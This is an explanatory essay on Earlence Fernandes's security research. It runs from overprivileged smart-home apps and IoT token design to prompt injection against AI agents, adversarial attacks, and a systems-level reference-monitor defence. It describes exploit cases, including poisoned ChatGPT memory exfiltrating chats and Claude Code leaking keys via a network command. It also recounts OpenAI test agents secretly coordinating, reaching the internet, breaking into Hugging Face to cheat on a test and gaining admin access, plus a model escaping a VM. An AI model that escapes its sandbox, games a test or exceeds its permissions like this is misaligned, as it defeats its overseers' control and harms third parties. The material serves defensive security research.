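# Earlence Fernandes on securing AI agents and systems built on AI models

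## Fernandes's work on smart homes and automation services

Earlence Fernandes is a computer security researcher whom UC San Diego lists as an associate professor of computer science and engineering. He argues that nobody should rely on an AI agent's model to keep a system secure. Instead, software outside the model should decide which actions go through, much as an operating system limits what a program can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper he wrote with researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, sets out this view.

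Fernandes worked on the security of other kinds of machines before he turned to AI agents. He earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2017 under Atul Prakash, a co-author of the early papers below. He spent three years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to UC San Diego, before moving to San Diego in 2022. He and his collaborators broke into smart homes, interfered with wireless bicycle gears and made image classifiers misread stop signs. Much of this work concerned permissions, which determine how much a piece of software may do on someone's behalf, and what happens when they allow too much.

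### Agents, prompt injection and least privilege

An agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by repeatedly calling tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who wants a text file summarizing what recent emails say about an event. Given that goal, the model picks the steps, which are to search the mailbox, open the relevant messages and write the file.

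In October 2024 Alex Albert, a lead at the AI company Anthropic, posted a receipt for three pepperoni pizzas that the company's assistant, Claude, had ordered. In IT Brew's *How Earlence Fernandes finds the holes in today's emerging tech*, Fernandes wondered what would happen if the shop's website contained something malicious that takes control of Claude and "changes your pizza order from 5 to 15". In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, text from an untrusted source, here a web page, makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker does not have to break into anyone's computer. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text, and it may act on instructions in the page.

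Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Fernandes defines it in much the same way in the abstract of his 2024 UC Irvine talk, *Least-Privilege Authorization for the Internet*, where he complains that real systems often follow a "principle" of maximum privilege and take access to everything. If the pizza agent could spend no more than the price of five pizzas, at one shop, the malicious page might still fool the model, but the order for fifteen would fail.

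### Overprivileged apps in the smart home

Fernandes's early research measured how far a real product departed from this principle. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined Samsung's SmartThings, a platform on which outside developers write small apps to control a household's locks, lights, alarms and sensors. SmartThings grants permissions in units called capabilities, each of which bundles commands, such as lock and unlock, with readings, such as whether the door is locked.

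The apps ran on the company's closed servers, so the researchers could not easily observe them running. They instead downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the store and 132 device handlers, the programs that connect apps to physical devices. The official documentation listed 66 commands, but the platform had 93, so they had to recover the full list from the platform itself. They then compared the rights each app held with the rights its code used.

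Of the 499 apps, 276 (55%) had access to commands or readings they never used, because the capabilities were too coarse. One app that only needed to lock doors automatically could also unlock them. A separate flaw affected 213 apps (43%). Once a user let an app use a device for any purpose, SmartThings gave the app every capability of that device, so a battery monitor with permission to check a lock's charge could also open the lock and change its codes. Developers could not prevent this. An earlier study of Android phones found that about a third of apps were overprivileged, largely because developers were confused, whereas the problems in SmartThings came mostly from the platform's design. Another 68 apps already used capabilities they had never requested, which would make the flaw harder to fix later.

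These counts measure opportunity and not abuse. To show what an attacker could do with the opportunity, the team built four attacks:

- They stole a login token by way of a badly written Android app, then used it to plant a new PIN in a door lock. The SmartThings app that carried out the command offered its users only locking and unlocking.
- They wrote a battery monitor that waited for the user to set a new lock code. The lock's handler announced the code in plain text to every app with any access to the lock, and the monitor forwarded it by text message.
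- With one line of attack code they faked a change in the home's status and switched off a "vacation mode" that turned lights on and off to deter burglars.
- They faked a carbon monoxide reading. A legitimate alarm app believed it and sounded the siren, which the attacking app had no permission to touch.

The fake alarm is the closest of the four to prompt injection, because the attacker fed false input to a program that controlled the siren rather than taking control of the siren itself.

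To find out whether people would install the battery monitor, the researchers described it to 22 SmartThings users without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested, 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, and only three thought it could send door codes to a remote server. The sample was very small and the choice was hypothetical, but the participants were enthusiasts, who should have understood the risk better than most buyers.

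SmartThings replied that its app approval process had kept the vulnerabilities from affecting any customer, and that it had already made several updates. The researchers had told the company about the vulnerabilities in December 2015. When they checked again a few weeks before publication, an attacker could still read and reprogram a lock's PIN, according to *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016), a University of Michigan release. Both accounts can be true because the attacks were demonstrations. But reviewing apps does not fix the underlying permissions, and the team had disguised the malicious part of its battery monitor app so that the source code looked harmless.

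Fernandes and colleagues also proposed grouping commands by the harm they could do. The platform treated turning an oven on and turning it off as a pair, although turning it off at the wrong moment spoils dinner and turning it on may start a fire. The researchers admitted that risk is hard to estimate and that users struggle with very fine permissions. Fernandes judges his own purchases in a similar way, by considering how bad the worst outcome would be and whether the convenience is worth it. He told IT Brew that he uses only physical keys, because "an internet connected door lock is just asking for trouble", but is content with a video doorbell, which will not let an attacker into the house. He also accepts electronic gear shifters on a bicycle, though he prefers wired ones.

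### FlowFence and the use of data after access

Finer permissions would have stopped the battery monitor, but they would not help with an app that has a good reason to hold two permissions that are dangerous in combination. For example, an app that unlocks the front door when it recognises a face needs the camera, and it needs the internet to notify the owner. An ordinary permission system would not prevent it from uploading the camera pictures.

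*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) addressed this case by making each app declare where its sensitive data will go and blocking every other route. The developer splits the app into code that handles sensitive data and code that coordinates the work but has no access to the data. The first kind runs inside sandboxes, sealed environments that FlowFence controls. When a sandboxed function finishes, the coordinating code receives only an "opaque handle", a reference that it can pass to another sandboxed function but cannot open.

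FlowFence labels each handle with the sources of the data behind it. In the example, the picture carries a camera label, and so does anything that the face-recognition function computes from it. When a function tries to send something out of the sandbox, FlowFence checks the label and destination against the declared policy, which allows camera data to go to the door lock but not to the internet. The handles also hide the size and type of the data and whether an error occurred. Otherwise, the outer code could behave differently depending on these details and leak information without copying the picture.

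The team converted three existing apps to use FlowFence, which increased their average length from 232 to 332 lines. A developer new to FlowFence needed five days to convert all three. Recognising a face and opening the door took 4.9% longer, a trivial delay, but the extra code is a real burden on developers, who may gain little from restricting their own apps. The team also assumed that the platform software was trustworthy and did not address side channels, which leak information through indirect signals such as timing. Fernandes returned to information-flow control, the general technique behind FlowFence, in later work on agents.

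### Automation services and stolen tokens

FlowFence was designed on the assumption that the platform could be trusted but the apps could not. Fernandes's next project made the opposite assumption. Trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT ("If This Then That") run rules across a user's accounts and devices, for example "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off my oven". To do so, the platform holds a token for each account, which is a credential that lets it act on the account without the user's password. Anyone who has a copy of the usual kind of token can use it.

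In *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a single break-in at a platform like IFTTT, which then kept the tokens of its 11 million users in one place, would expose everyone's tokens. The tokens were also far too powerful. IFTTT deliberately offered no rule for deleting files from Google Drive, but its token still allowed this. Other tokens allowed stopping a home security camera's recording or replacing the firmware on a chip. Part of the reason was convenience, since one broad token per service let users approve access once instead of for every new rule.

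The researchers considered monitoring for suspicious behaviour and rejected it as a main defence, since an attacker can do harm until the monitor notices. Their own design, the Decentralized Trigger-Action Platform, moves the powerful token to an app on the user's phone and leaves the cloud service with weak ones:

1. The user connects a service once, and the phone app receives a broad "transfer token", which it never shares with the cloud.
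2. When the user creates a rule, the phone app exchanges the transfer token for tokens tied to that rule, without another permission prompt. Such a token permits one function with fixed settings, such as setting a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit.
3. When the smoke alarm goes off, the alarm's service signs a statement to that effect. The cloud platform has to present the statement to the oven's service, which checks the signature and the time before it acts.

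An attacker who took over the whole cloud platform could then turn off a user's oven only if the user had made a rule to do so when the smoke alarm went off, and smoke had set off the alarm shortly before. The attacker also could not alter data in transit without being detected. The design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and cut throughput by 2.5%. It did not stop a compromised platform from reading the data that passed through it or blocking rules from running, and it required the online services to change their software, though only by about one line of code with the team's library.

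Later work addressed how much user data trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT can read. *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms* (2022), by Chen, Alhanahnah, Fernandes and colleagues, described a rule that posts a message on Slack with the sender and subject of any email from the user's bank, but only between 9 am and 5 pm. The platform also received the body of each email, at all hours. Their system, minTAP, relies on the fact that the rule already specifies the data it needs. It analyses the rule on the user's device and signs the result so that the platform cannot change it. The email service then blanks out everything the rule doesn't need before it sends the data. IFTTT needs no modification.

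The team tested minTAP on 34,419 real IFTTT rules that draw on private sources such as email, documents and location. For the median rule, it withheld four pieces of information that IFTTT had been receiving but did not need. About 79% of the rules involved at least one unneeded item that the team classed as highly sensitive, though this figure is rough because they judged sensitivity from keywords in the items' names. For rules with custom code, the more precise version of minTAP reduced the email service's capacity by up to half, a good deal more overhead than the 2018 design added. Chen and colleagues also found that platforms had not fixed the overpowered tokens described in the 2018 paper, although workable protections with low overhead had existed for four years.

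### From Zoom to ChatGPT

Office software has the same problem. When Zoom connects to Google Calendar, it receives a token with broad access to the user's data. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024), including Fernandes, let the app's developer attach a small program to the token that narrows what the token permits. In this example, Google's server would run the program on each request. The limits can depend on what the app has done before as well as the current request.

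Fernandes connected this research to AI agents in 2024, in the talk with the "maximum privilege" complaint. He gave the talk, "Least-Privilege Authorization for the Internet: From Zoom to ChatGPT and Beyond", at Stony Brook in August and at UC Irvine in November. The abstract presents Zoom's calendar access and the sandboxing of agents "like ChatGPT" as applications of one principle. It does not explain the parallel, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the papers, not his own statement.

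IFTTT and a pizza-ordering agent both hold broad authority over several of a user's accounts, and both use it in response to outside input such as a sensor reading, an email or a web page. The damage an attacker could do depends on how much authority the intermediary holds, however small its job. An agent is easier to attack, because the attacker in Fernandes's pizza example only has to put text on a website, while the attacker in the 2018 paper had to take over a cloud service.

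The earlier solutions are also harder to transfer to agents because each took its limits from something a person had already written down: an app's declared data flows, a user's rule, or a developer's account of what the app requires. Cao and colleagues base their whole framework on the premise that the developer always knows the minimum the app requires. With an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, there is no app or app developer, only a request in ordinary language that may change during the conversation. A narrow token would restrain an agent as well as it restrains IFTTT if someone can work out how narrow it should be.

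## Why Fernandes does not rely on making models robust

Most attempts to stop prompt injection try to improve the model, for example by training it to ignore instructions in a web page or an email. These model-level defences depend on how the model behaves. Fernandes thinks they help, but doubts they will ever be dependable enough to use alone. He bases this doubt partly on the history of ordinary software and partly on a decade in which he and others repeatedly broke machine-learning models.

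### Stack smashing and jailbreaks

In a May 2025 Bluesky post, Fernandes compared prompt injection to the stack smashing of the 1990s. He and his co-authors repeat the comparison in *May I have your Attention* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025).

Stack smashing exploits programs that do not check the length of their input. Such a program stores incoming data in a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, and any excess spills into neighbouring memory. On the stack, where a program keeps track of the functions it is running, the neighbouring memory includes the address where the processor continues once the current function ends. An attacker could send input that contained machine instructions and replaced this address with the location of those instructions. When the function ended, the processor would run them, even though the program was meant to handle the input as data.

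Careful programming prevents this, but programmers make mistakes, so hardware designers added a second protection. The operating system can mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Incoming data goes into writable memory, and the processor will not run anything stored there. The rule works whatever the data contains, so nobody has to recognise the attack. Attackers learned to get around the rule by reusing code already in executable memory, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes in a footnote, though it still calls the rule foundational.

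Language models have no such rule. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train a model to treat everything inside them as data, but the model usually does so, not always. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a "probabilistic NX bit". The NX ("no-execute") bit is the hardware mark that stops the processor from running data as code. A probabilistic version would sometimes let an attacker's code run, so it would not be reliable protection.

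The comparison is imperfect, because an agent should sometimes follow instructions that it finds in data. It may have to learn how to use an unfamiliar service from the service's documentation, and a strict ban would make it much less useful. Fernandes and his co-authors also expect a true separation, if anyone can build one, to stop many prompt injections but not all. For example, if a tool's description contains a misleading example, the agent may copy it and make a harmful request without obeying any instruction.

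A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets a model to produce text its developer forbids. In December 2024, Fernandes again borrowed from operating systems and defined it as a privilege escalation, an attack in which a person or program gains rights that nobody granted. This definition suits agents better, since a hijacked agent can send emails and delete files as well as write forbidden text.

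### Stop signs and the defences that failed

Fernandes had seen models fail under attack well before he worked on agents. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Many early examples were image files with changes too small for a person to notice. It was unclear how much this mattered for a car, because its camera may not pick up such small changes and photographs a sign from constantly shifting distances and angles.

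Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a team that included Fernandes, tried it on a real stop sign. They covered parts of the sign with black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti or street art, that were meant to make an image classifier see a 45 mph speed limit. They tested the sign in two ways:

- In the stationary test they photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier read "Speed Limit 45" every time.
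- In the drive-by test they filmed it with a smartphone from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. The classifier read "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of them.

The same classifier read a clean stop sign correctly in every test, so the stickers caused the errors. But some misreadings were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Stickers made for a second classifier worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

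These results are less alarming for drivers than they sound. The team had built both classifiers, knew their inner workings, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser cropping, the first classifier labelled the sign as the intended speed limit 70% of the time and the second 60%, although both still failed to recognise a stop sign in at least 90% of cases. A car also needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which Fernandes's team shared its data, reached the conclusion in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack had fooled a detector called YOLO. They concluded only that future defences should not count on distance, angle and other physical disturbances to spoil an attack.

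Defences designed for the purpose did not do much better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their creators claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to an image would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defences stopped the standard attacks only by making the gradient useless, sometimes by accident, and left the models' weaknesses in place. With better attacks, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For four of the six, each tested on its own, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

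The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the designers' claims for the better of the two, so not every defence failed. But even this defence, the best of those that survived, was only 47% accurate under attack, on a set of photographs where an ordinary model gets 95% right when nobody interferes.

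Fernandes and his co-authors cite this study when they write that attackers repeatedly evaded model-based defences in the days of computer vision. The study covers a single conference and leaves out two defences backed by mathematical proofs, so it cannot show that every defence must fail. It shows that a defence can pass the tests of its time and still be broken within months, because an attacker needs to find only one of the many ways through that the defender has to rule out.

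Pandya and colleagues suggest that language models may be harder to defend than image classifiers because attacks on text don't have to stay small. An attack on an image does, or people will notice the tampering, but an agent may read very long web pages and emails that its user never looks at. Many models now accept images, audio and video, which exposes them to the older kind of attack too.

### What a 99% success rate is worth

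Christodorescu and colleagues give a simple illustration of why a good average is not enough. Suppose a monitor, the component that checks each requested action, correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. They leave it there, but the arithmetic is easy to finish. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

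1 − 0.99^*n*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Raising a monitor's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% delays a successful attack but doesn't prevent one. The chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts instead of 100. Those attempts can take little effort, since one poisoned web page may reach hundreds of agents.

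The formula depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, which can make it overstate or understate the risk. A hundred small variations on a trick that the monitor recognises may all fail for the same reason, in which case the true risk is lower than the formula gives. A provider can also lower the risk by suspending an account after a few suspicious attempts. But a competent attacker adapts each attempt based on which earlier ones came close, so the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

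The 99% figure is also limited because it is an average over some set of test cases, and an attacker looks for the cases where the monitor fails. If a single phrase reliably gets past the monitor, anyone who finds it can use it to succeed every time.

### Tests on language models

Fernandes's group has tested language models in a similar way. *Imprompter* (2024) showed that crafted prompts could make language-model agents misuse their tools. Two papers from 2025 measured how well particular models and defences withstand attacks.

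In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) studied Gemini models through Google's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They found that the progress figures the service reported could help an attacker strengthen a prompt injection. Their test used 40 hand-written injections from PurpleLlama, Meta's published collection of security tests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the injected instructions without mentioning that anything was odd.

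| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Control version, without Google's figures | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Full attack | 65% | 82% |

In the control version, an attacker who made many changes without useful feedback and kept the best still did considerably better than one who used the original text. The full attack cost under $10 in fees for the whole experiment, though a single example took around 15 hours on the older model, 1.0 Pro, and 60 on the newer one, 1.5 Flash. The attack mostly failed in one category, injections that tried to send the user to a fake password-reset page, where it succeeded in about 10% of cases on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro.

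The team told Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted the settings that the attack relied on. This blocked the attack but did not make the models harder to fool. It also took some control away from honest customers, a trade-off that Labunets and colleagues regard as the central problem. Both models are now old, and the percentages don't necessarily apply to their successors.

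The second paper, by Pandya and colleagues, tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to recognise special markers between instructions and data. Hand-written injections had almost never worked against either one, and SecAlign had also reduced the success rate of a powerful automated attack to nearly zero. The researchers tried a new automated attack on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The goal was only to make the model begin its answer with the word "Hacked".

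Their abstract reports success rates of up to 70%, and some of the detailed results are higher. Against SecAlign, an attack of the length its designers had allowed succeeded in 75% of cases on Mistral but only 20% on Llama. Five more tokens (words or parts of words) raised the Llama figure to 57.5%. With 15 more, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases on Mistral and 72.5% on Llama. StruQ was weaker still. The older automated attack alone broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral and 23 on Llama, and the new one then broke most of the remainder on Mistral and about half on Llama.

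The test was severe because the attackers had complete access to the model and knew everything in its input, including the user's request, which the paper calls "often unrealistic". It used only 40 examples, and the attacks only had to make the model print a word, which is much less serious than stealing someone's files. The results therefore do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed against a commercial agent, but they show that the earlier figure of nearly zero reflected the attacks that SecAlign's designers had tried, and that a better attack raised it within a year.

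### The case for relying on robust models

An opponent could accept all of this and still think that Fernandes asks for too much. Most attackers have neither a copy of the model nor access to the user's request, so tests that assume they have both exaggerate the danger. Labunets and colleagues report that Google made 15 million queries with internal access when testing Gemini 1.5 Flash, and achieved success rates of between 0% and 9%. Google was looking for injections that work across many situations, which is harder than attacking one example at a time but arguably closer to what a criminal would want. Newer models also seem more resistant to injections. Those hidden in program code succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash.

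A low failure rate may also be good enough. Suppose one page in 10,000 that an agent reads contains an injection, and the model resists 99% of them. Then one page in a million leads to a successful attack. If the worst outcome is ten unwanted pizzas, a refund costs far less than redesigning the agent. People accept spam filters and fraud checks on the same basis, without proof that they catch everything.

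*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out the objection that system-level defences, which software outside the model enforces, require developers to rebuild their products and make agents slower and less useful. A better model avoids these drawbacks, and every product that uses the model benefits at once. Developers are already choosing protections that avoid interrupting the user. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic recently made "auto mode" the default protection against prompt injection in its coding agent, Claude Code. However, Johann Rehberger, one of Fernandes's co-authors, reports an attack on it that works 80% of the time.

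### The reply, and a conjecture

Fernandes and his co-authors value robustness but object to making it the only barrier. Christodorescu and colleagues describe hardening a component as valuable but "rarely sufficient on its own", and the position paper calls for other protections to complement it.

One of their arguments is that a fully robust model would have to judge correctly every time whether to follow a request it reads. Suppose an agent reads an email from a colleague that says "please send me the budget". Whether it should comply depends on who the colleague is and what the user wants, and the user may never have said. This is a fair point, but it also applies to permissions, because whoever writes them for the agent has to settle the same question.

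The position paper argues that language models are unpredictable, since their behaviour can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness, and small changes to the input can produce very different actions. But chance alone does not make a protection unacceptable. Everyone relies on encryption even though an attacker might guess the key, because mathematicians have good reasons to think that the chance is minuscule and that cleverness will not improve it much. The paper acknowledges that traditional security accepts probabilities of this sort. Nobody can offer a similar bound for a language model, because its failure rate can only be estimated from tests, and the next attacker may try something that the testers did not think of.

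The same difficulty arises when a developer adds a second model to watch the first. Fernandes and his co-authors doubt that the two would fail independently, because models learn from similar data, so an input that fools the agent is more likely than usual to fool the monitor too. If two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks were independent, they would together miss only one in 10,000, and a hundred attempts would have about a 1% chance of success. Fernandes and his co-authors would rather combine barriers that work in different ways, so that a trick that gets past the model does not also get past the rest. A second model may still add some protection, and experiments could measure how much in each case.

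The position paper's boldest claim is that persistent attackers will always evade model-based defences that try to separate instructions from data. The paper presents this as a conjecture ("we conjecture"). The evidence is that such defences have repeatedly been broken, first in vision and then in language, but no theorem rules out a defence that works. Christodorescu and colleagues are similarly tentative, calling provable defences on top of a probabilistic component "perhaps impossible".

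Their practical advice holds even if the conjecture is false, because nobody can yet say how often a determined attacker will succeed, and some things agents can do, such as deleting data or sending secrets to a stranger, are hard or impossible to undo. A failure rate of one in a hundred is tolerable in an agent that can only spend the price of five pizzas at one shop, but much less so in one with free access to a company's email.

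## Treating the model as an untrusted program

If nobody can say how often a model will be fooled, engineers can instead build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Similarly, an operating system limits the files and devices that each program on a laptop can reach, without trying to judge whether the program is safe to trust.

Fernandes proposed applying this approach to AI in a talk at UC San Diego's 2025 summit on generative AI. In the abstract, he contrasts methods that protect a model in isolation with a "systems approach", which considers security from end to end. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and classifies the model as an untrusted component. Fernandes wrote it with the same thirteen co-authors as the 2025 survey by Christodorescu and colleagues, so the arguments are not his alone.

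### One request, step by step

A security policy is a set of explicit rules for which actions and flows of information are allowed. For the agent that summarizes emails about an event and saves the result in a text file, the policy might allow searching and reading the mailbox and writing one new file.

1. The model reads the user's request and proposes an action, such as searching the mailbox for the event's name. Nothing has happened yet, because the proposal is only text.
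2. The reference monitor, a piece of software outside the model, compares the proposal with the policy. The policy allows searching, so the search runs and the results go back to the model.
3. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The model falls for it and proposes sending an email.
4. The policy does not allow sending, so the monitor refuses. The model can propose the same thing again with a better excuse, but the monitor checks only the action.

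The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Here it includes the monitor, the policy, and the operating system and hardware that stop the agent from changing or bypassing them. It excludes the model and the emails, web pages and tool descriptions that the model reads. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it marks the parts whose failure would break the system's security. Designers therefore try to keep the list short and each part simple enough to check.

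Many existing agents include the model in the trusted computing base. A developer does this, perhaps without meaning to, by relying on training to stop the model from leaking data. Using a second model as the monitor or to write the policy means trusting that model too. The position paper objects that nobody has a precise specification of what such a model should allow after every possible history, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended rules. Engineers can at least attempt such a proof for a conventional monitor.

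In this design, the model still interprets the request and plans the steps, and a more robust model will propose fewer bad actions. Only the decision to allow a protected action must be independent of the model.

### Five principles and eleven attacks

The authors work from five principles of computer security. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, go back at least to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Attacks on real products show what happens when systems don't follow these five principles.

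- **Least privilege** applies to agents as it did to smart-home apps. The coding agent Devin had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet, with no limit on what it could expose, and a malicious web page got the agent to publish its entire file system.
- **Tamper resistance** means that neither an attacker nor the agent can alter the trusted computing base. Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it was free to run automatically.
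- **Complete mediation** means that the monitor checks every request and none can bypass the check. On DeepSeek's chat platform, an attacker could encode a malicious script to get it past the input filter, then have the model decode it.
- **Secure information flow** means limiting where data may go, as FlowFence did for smart-home apps. A coding agent may need a secret key to upload finished software, but it should be able to send the key only to the upload service.
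- **Allowance for human error**, which the authors call the "human weak link", means that security should not depend on people making a good judgement every time. The authors also apply it to agents, after a web page talked one into copying and running a malicious command, a trick that criminals had already used on people.

Several principles apply to the poisoned ChatGPT memory attack. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, one of the fourteen authors, found a way to turn ChatGPT's Mac app into spyware. The app's memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. A web page or document with hidden instructions could get the app to save those instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker, even after the user had closed the page. It sent them by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's data in the image's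 address.

Two rules would have helped. First, text from an untrusted page may not enter a store that the agent trusts, at least without the user's approval. Second, the app may not automatically contact a server that nobody has approved. The second rule is stronger because it stops this leak even when the memory is already poisoned. OpenAI's fix follows this approach by checking addresses before ChatGPT connects to them. Christodorescu and colleagues say only that the fix makes leaks more difficult. They point out that deciding whether a website is trustworthy often takes a classifier, another model that an attacker may fool.

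In the Claude Code leak that Rehberger reported in 2025, an instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them to the attacker. To guard against such attacks, Anthropic had made Claude Code ask the user before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. But it ran one ordinary network-testing command without asking, and that command could send out a secret as part of the address it looked up.

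Christodorescu and colleagues would let such commands contact only trusted or user-approved domains. They class the case as a failure of least privilege and information flow. It looks just as much like a failure of complete mediation, since a check existed and one route bypassed it. Willison describes a similar hole in an agent from the data company Snowflake, where an attacker hid a download inside a command that the product treated as safe. He doesn't trust any list of safe commands, and would rather assume that the agent can do anything its process can do, and restrict the process.

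In the position paper's table, all eleven attacks violate secure information flow and six violate least privilege. These counts are rough. The text also lists a lack of least privilege as a partial cause of the ChatGPT attack, which would make seven. In the 2025 version, the table marks two principles as violated by an attack on the code editor Cursor, while the description lists four. The information flow count is not very surprising, because a prompt injection almost by definition lets untrusted text influence something it shouldn't.

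The choice of cases matters more, because ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's own blog and the authors worked out afterwards which principles would have helped. They did not build a system with these protections and let anyone attack it. For some cases, they say the necessary mechanism is still an open problem. The cases are good evidence that familiar mistakes explain many attacks on agents, but weak evidence that a system built on the five principles would have withstood them.

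### Asking the user

Many products ask the user to approve doubtful actions. Fernandes told Ars Technica in November 2025 that these prompts are no longer a real security boundary once people click "yes" out of habit.

The authors take a similar view of ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. In Rehberger's attack, a malicious page on the code-sharing site GitHub led Operator to another site where the user was logged in. Operator copied the user's personal details there and pasted them into a page the attacker controlled. Asking the user to confirm every move between pages might have stopped the attack, but the authors reject this because users may lack the expertise or patience. Each step also looks fairly harmless on its own, so the user would have to see where the sequence was leading.

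Even so, they recommend human approval in several other places, such as before an agent changes its own security settings or pastes something from a browser into a terminal. These events should be rare, and the user has some chance of noticing one that is out of place. Their recommendation that Microsoft 365 Copilot require approval whenever it accesses sensitive data is harder to defend. Copilot reads people's work email, so users could have to approve a large share of ordinary requests, and people who are prompted that often learn to click "yes" automatically.

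Approval also fails when people turn it off. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the relevant tool or switched on a mode that keeps prompts to a minimum. Such modes exist because constant prompts are tiresome, and people will turn off a protection that annoys them enough.

Anthropic's auto mode avoids the problem by letting a model decide instead of the user, which puts a model back in the trusted computing base. Willison reports that in a few runs of Rehberger's attack on auto mode, Claude detected that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys.

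### Breaking out of the sandbox

That advice is only as good as the sandbox. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in anything its developers build to confine it. The position paper cites the cryptographer Green's post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) for this objection and discusses its best-known example, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

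According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity tests, mainly on a research model that it did not plan to release, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could use a shared service to install software packages. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on this service and make it contact the internet on their behalf. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find a way to cheat on the test, and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

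In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service out, and OpenAI rebuilt it. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

Fernandes and his co-authors reply that OpenAI had not fully implemented three of the principles. It had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the package service offered an indirect one, so mediation was incomplete. Agents could write where other agents could read, so information flowed between runs that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. Access intended for fetching packages also let the agents send requests to any site, far more privilege than they needed. They conclude that the incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective.

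Blaming an escape on a failure to implement the principles is informative only if a competent engineer could have found the faults beforehand. Any agent that escapes has found a route that nobody blocked, so one could describe every escape this way, and no incident would ever count against the principles. OpenAI had turned off some of the model's safeguards, but that doesn't defend the principles either, because they are supposed to keep the system secure even when the model misbehaves.

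There is decent evidence that one could have. Keirstead, an outside expert interviewed by The Stack, said the agents should have asked an operator outside the sandbox to fetch packages and put them in a read-only location. That would have removed both the message board and the relay to the internet. He also questioned why the environment had any way out, since high-security tests commonly use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thought even a freely available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape in most networks. OpenAI, however, says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service.

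Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) presents a harder case for the authors. A tester at the security firm challenged an OpenAI model to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that people often use as a sandbox. The model succeeded three times, even after he had installed the latest software, and in the last escape it used flaws that nobody had known about. A perfect policy is useless if the software that enforces it is broken, and here the fault was in the trusted computing base itself.

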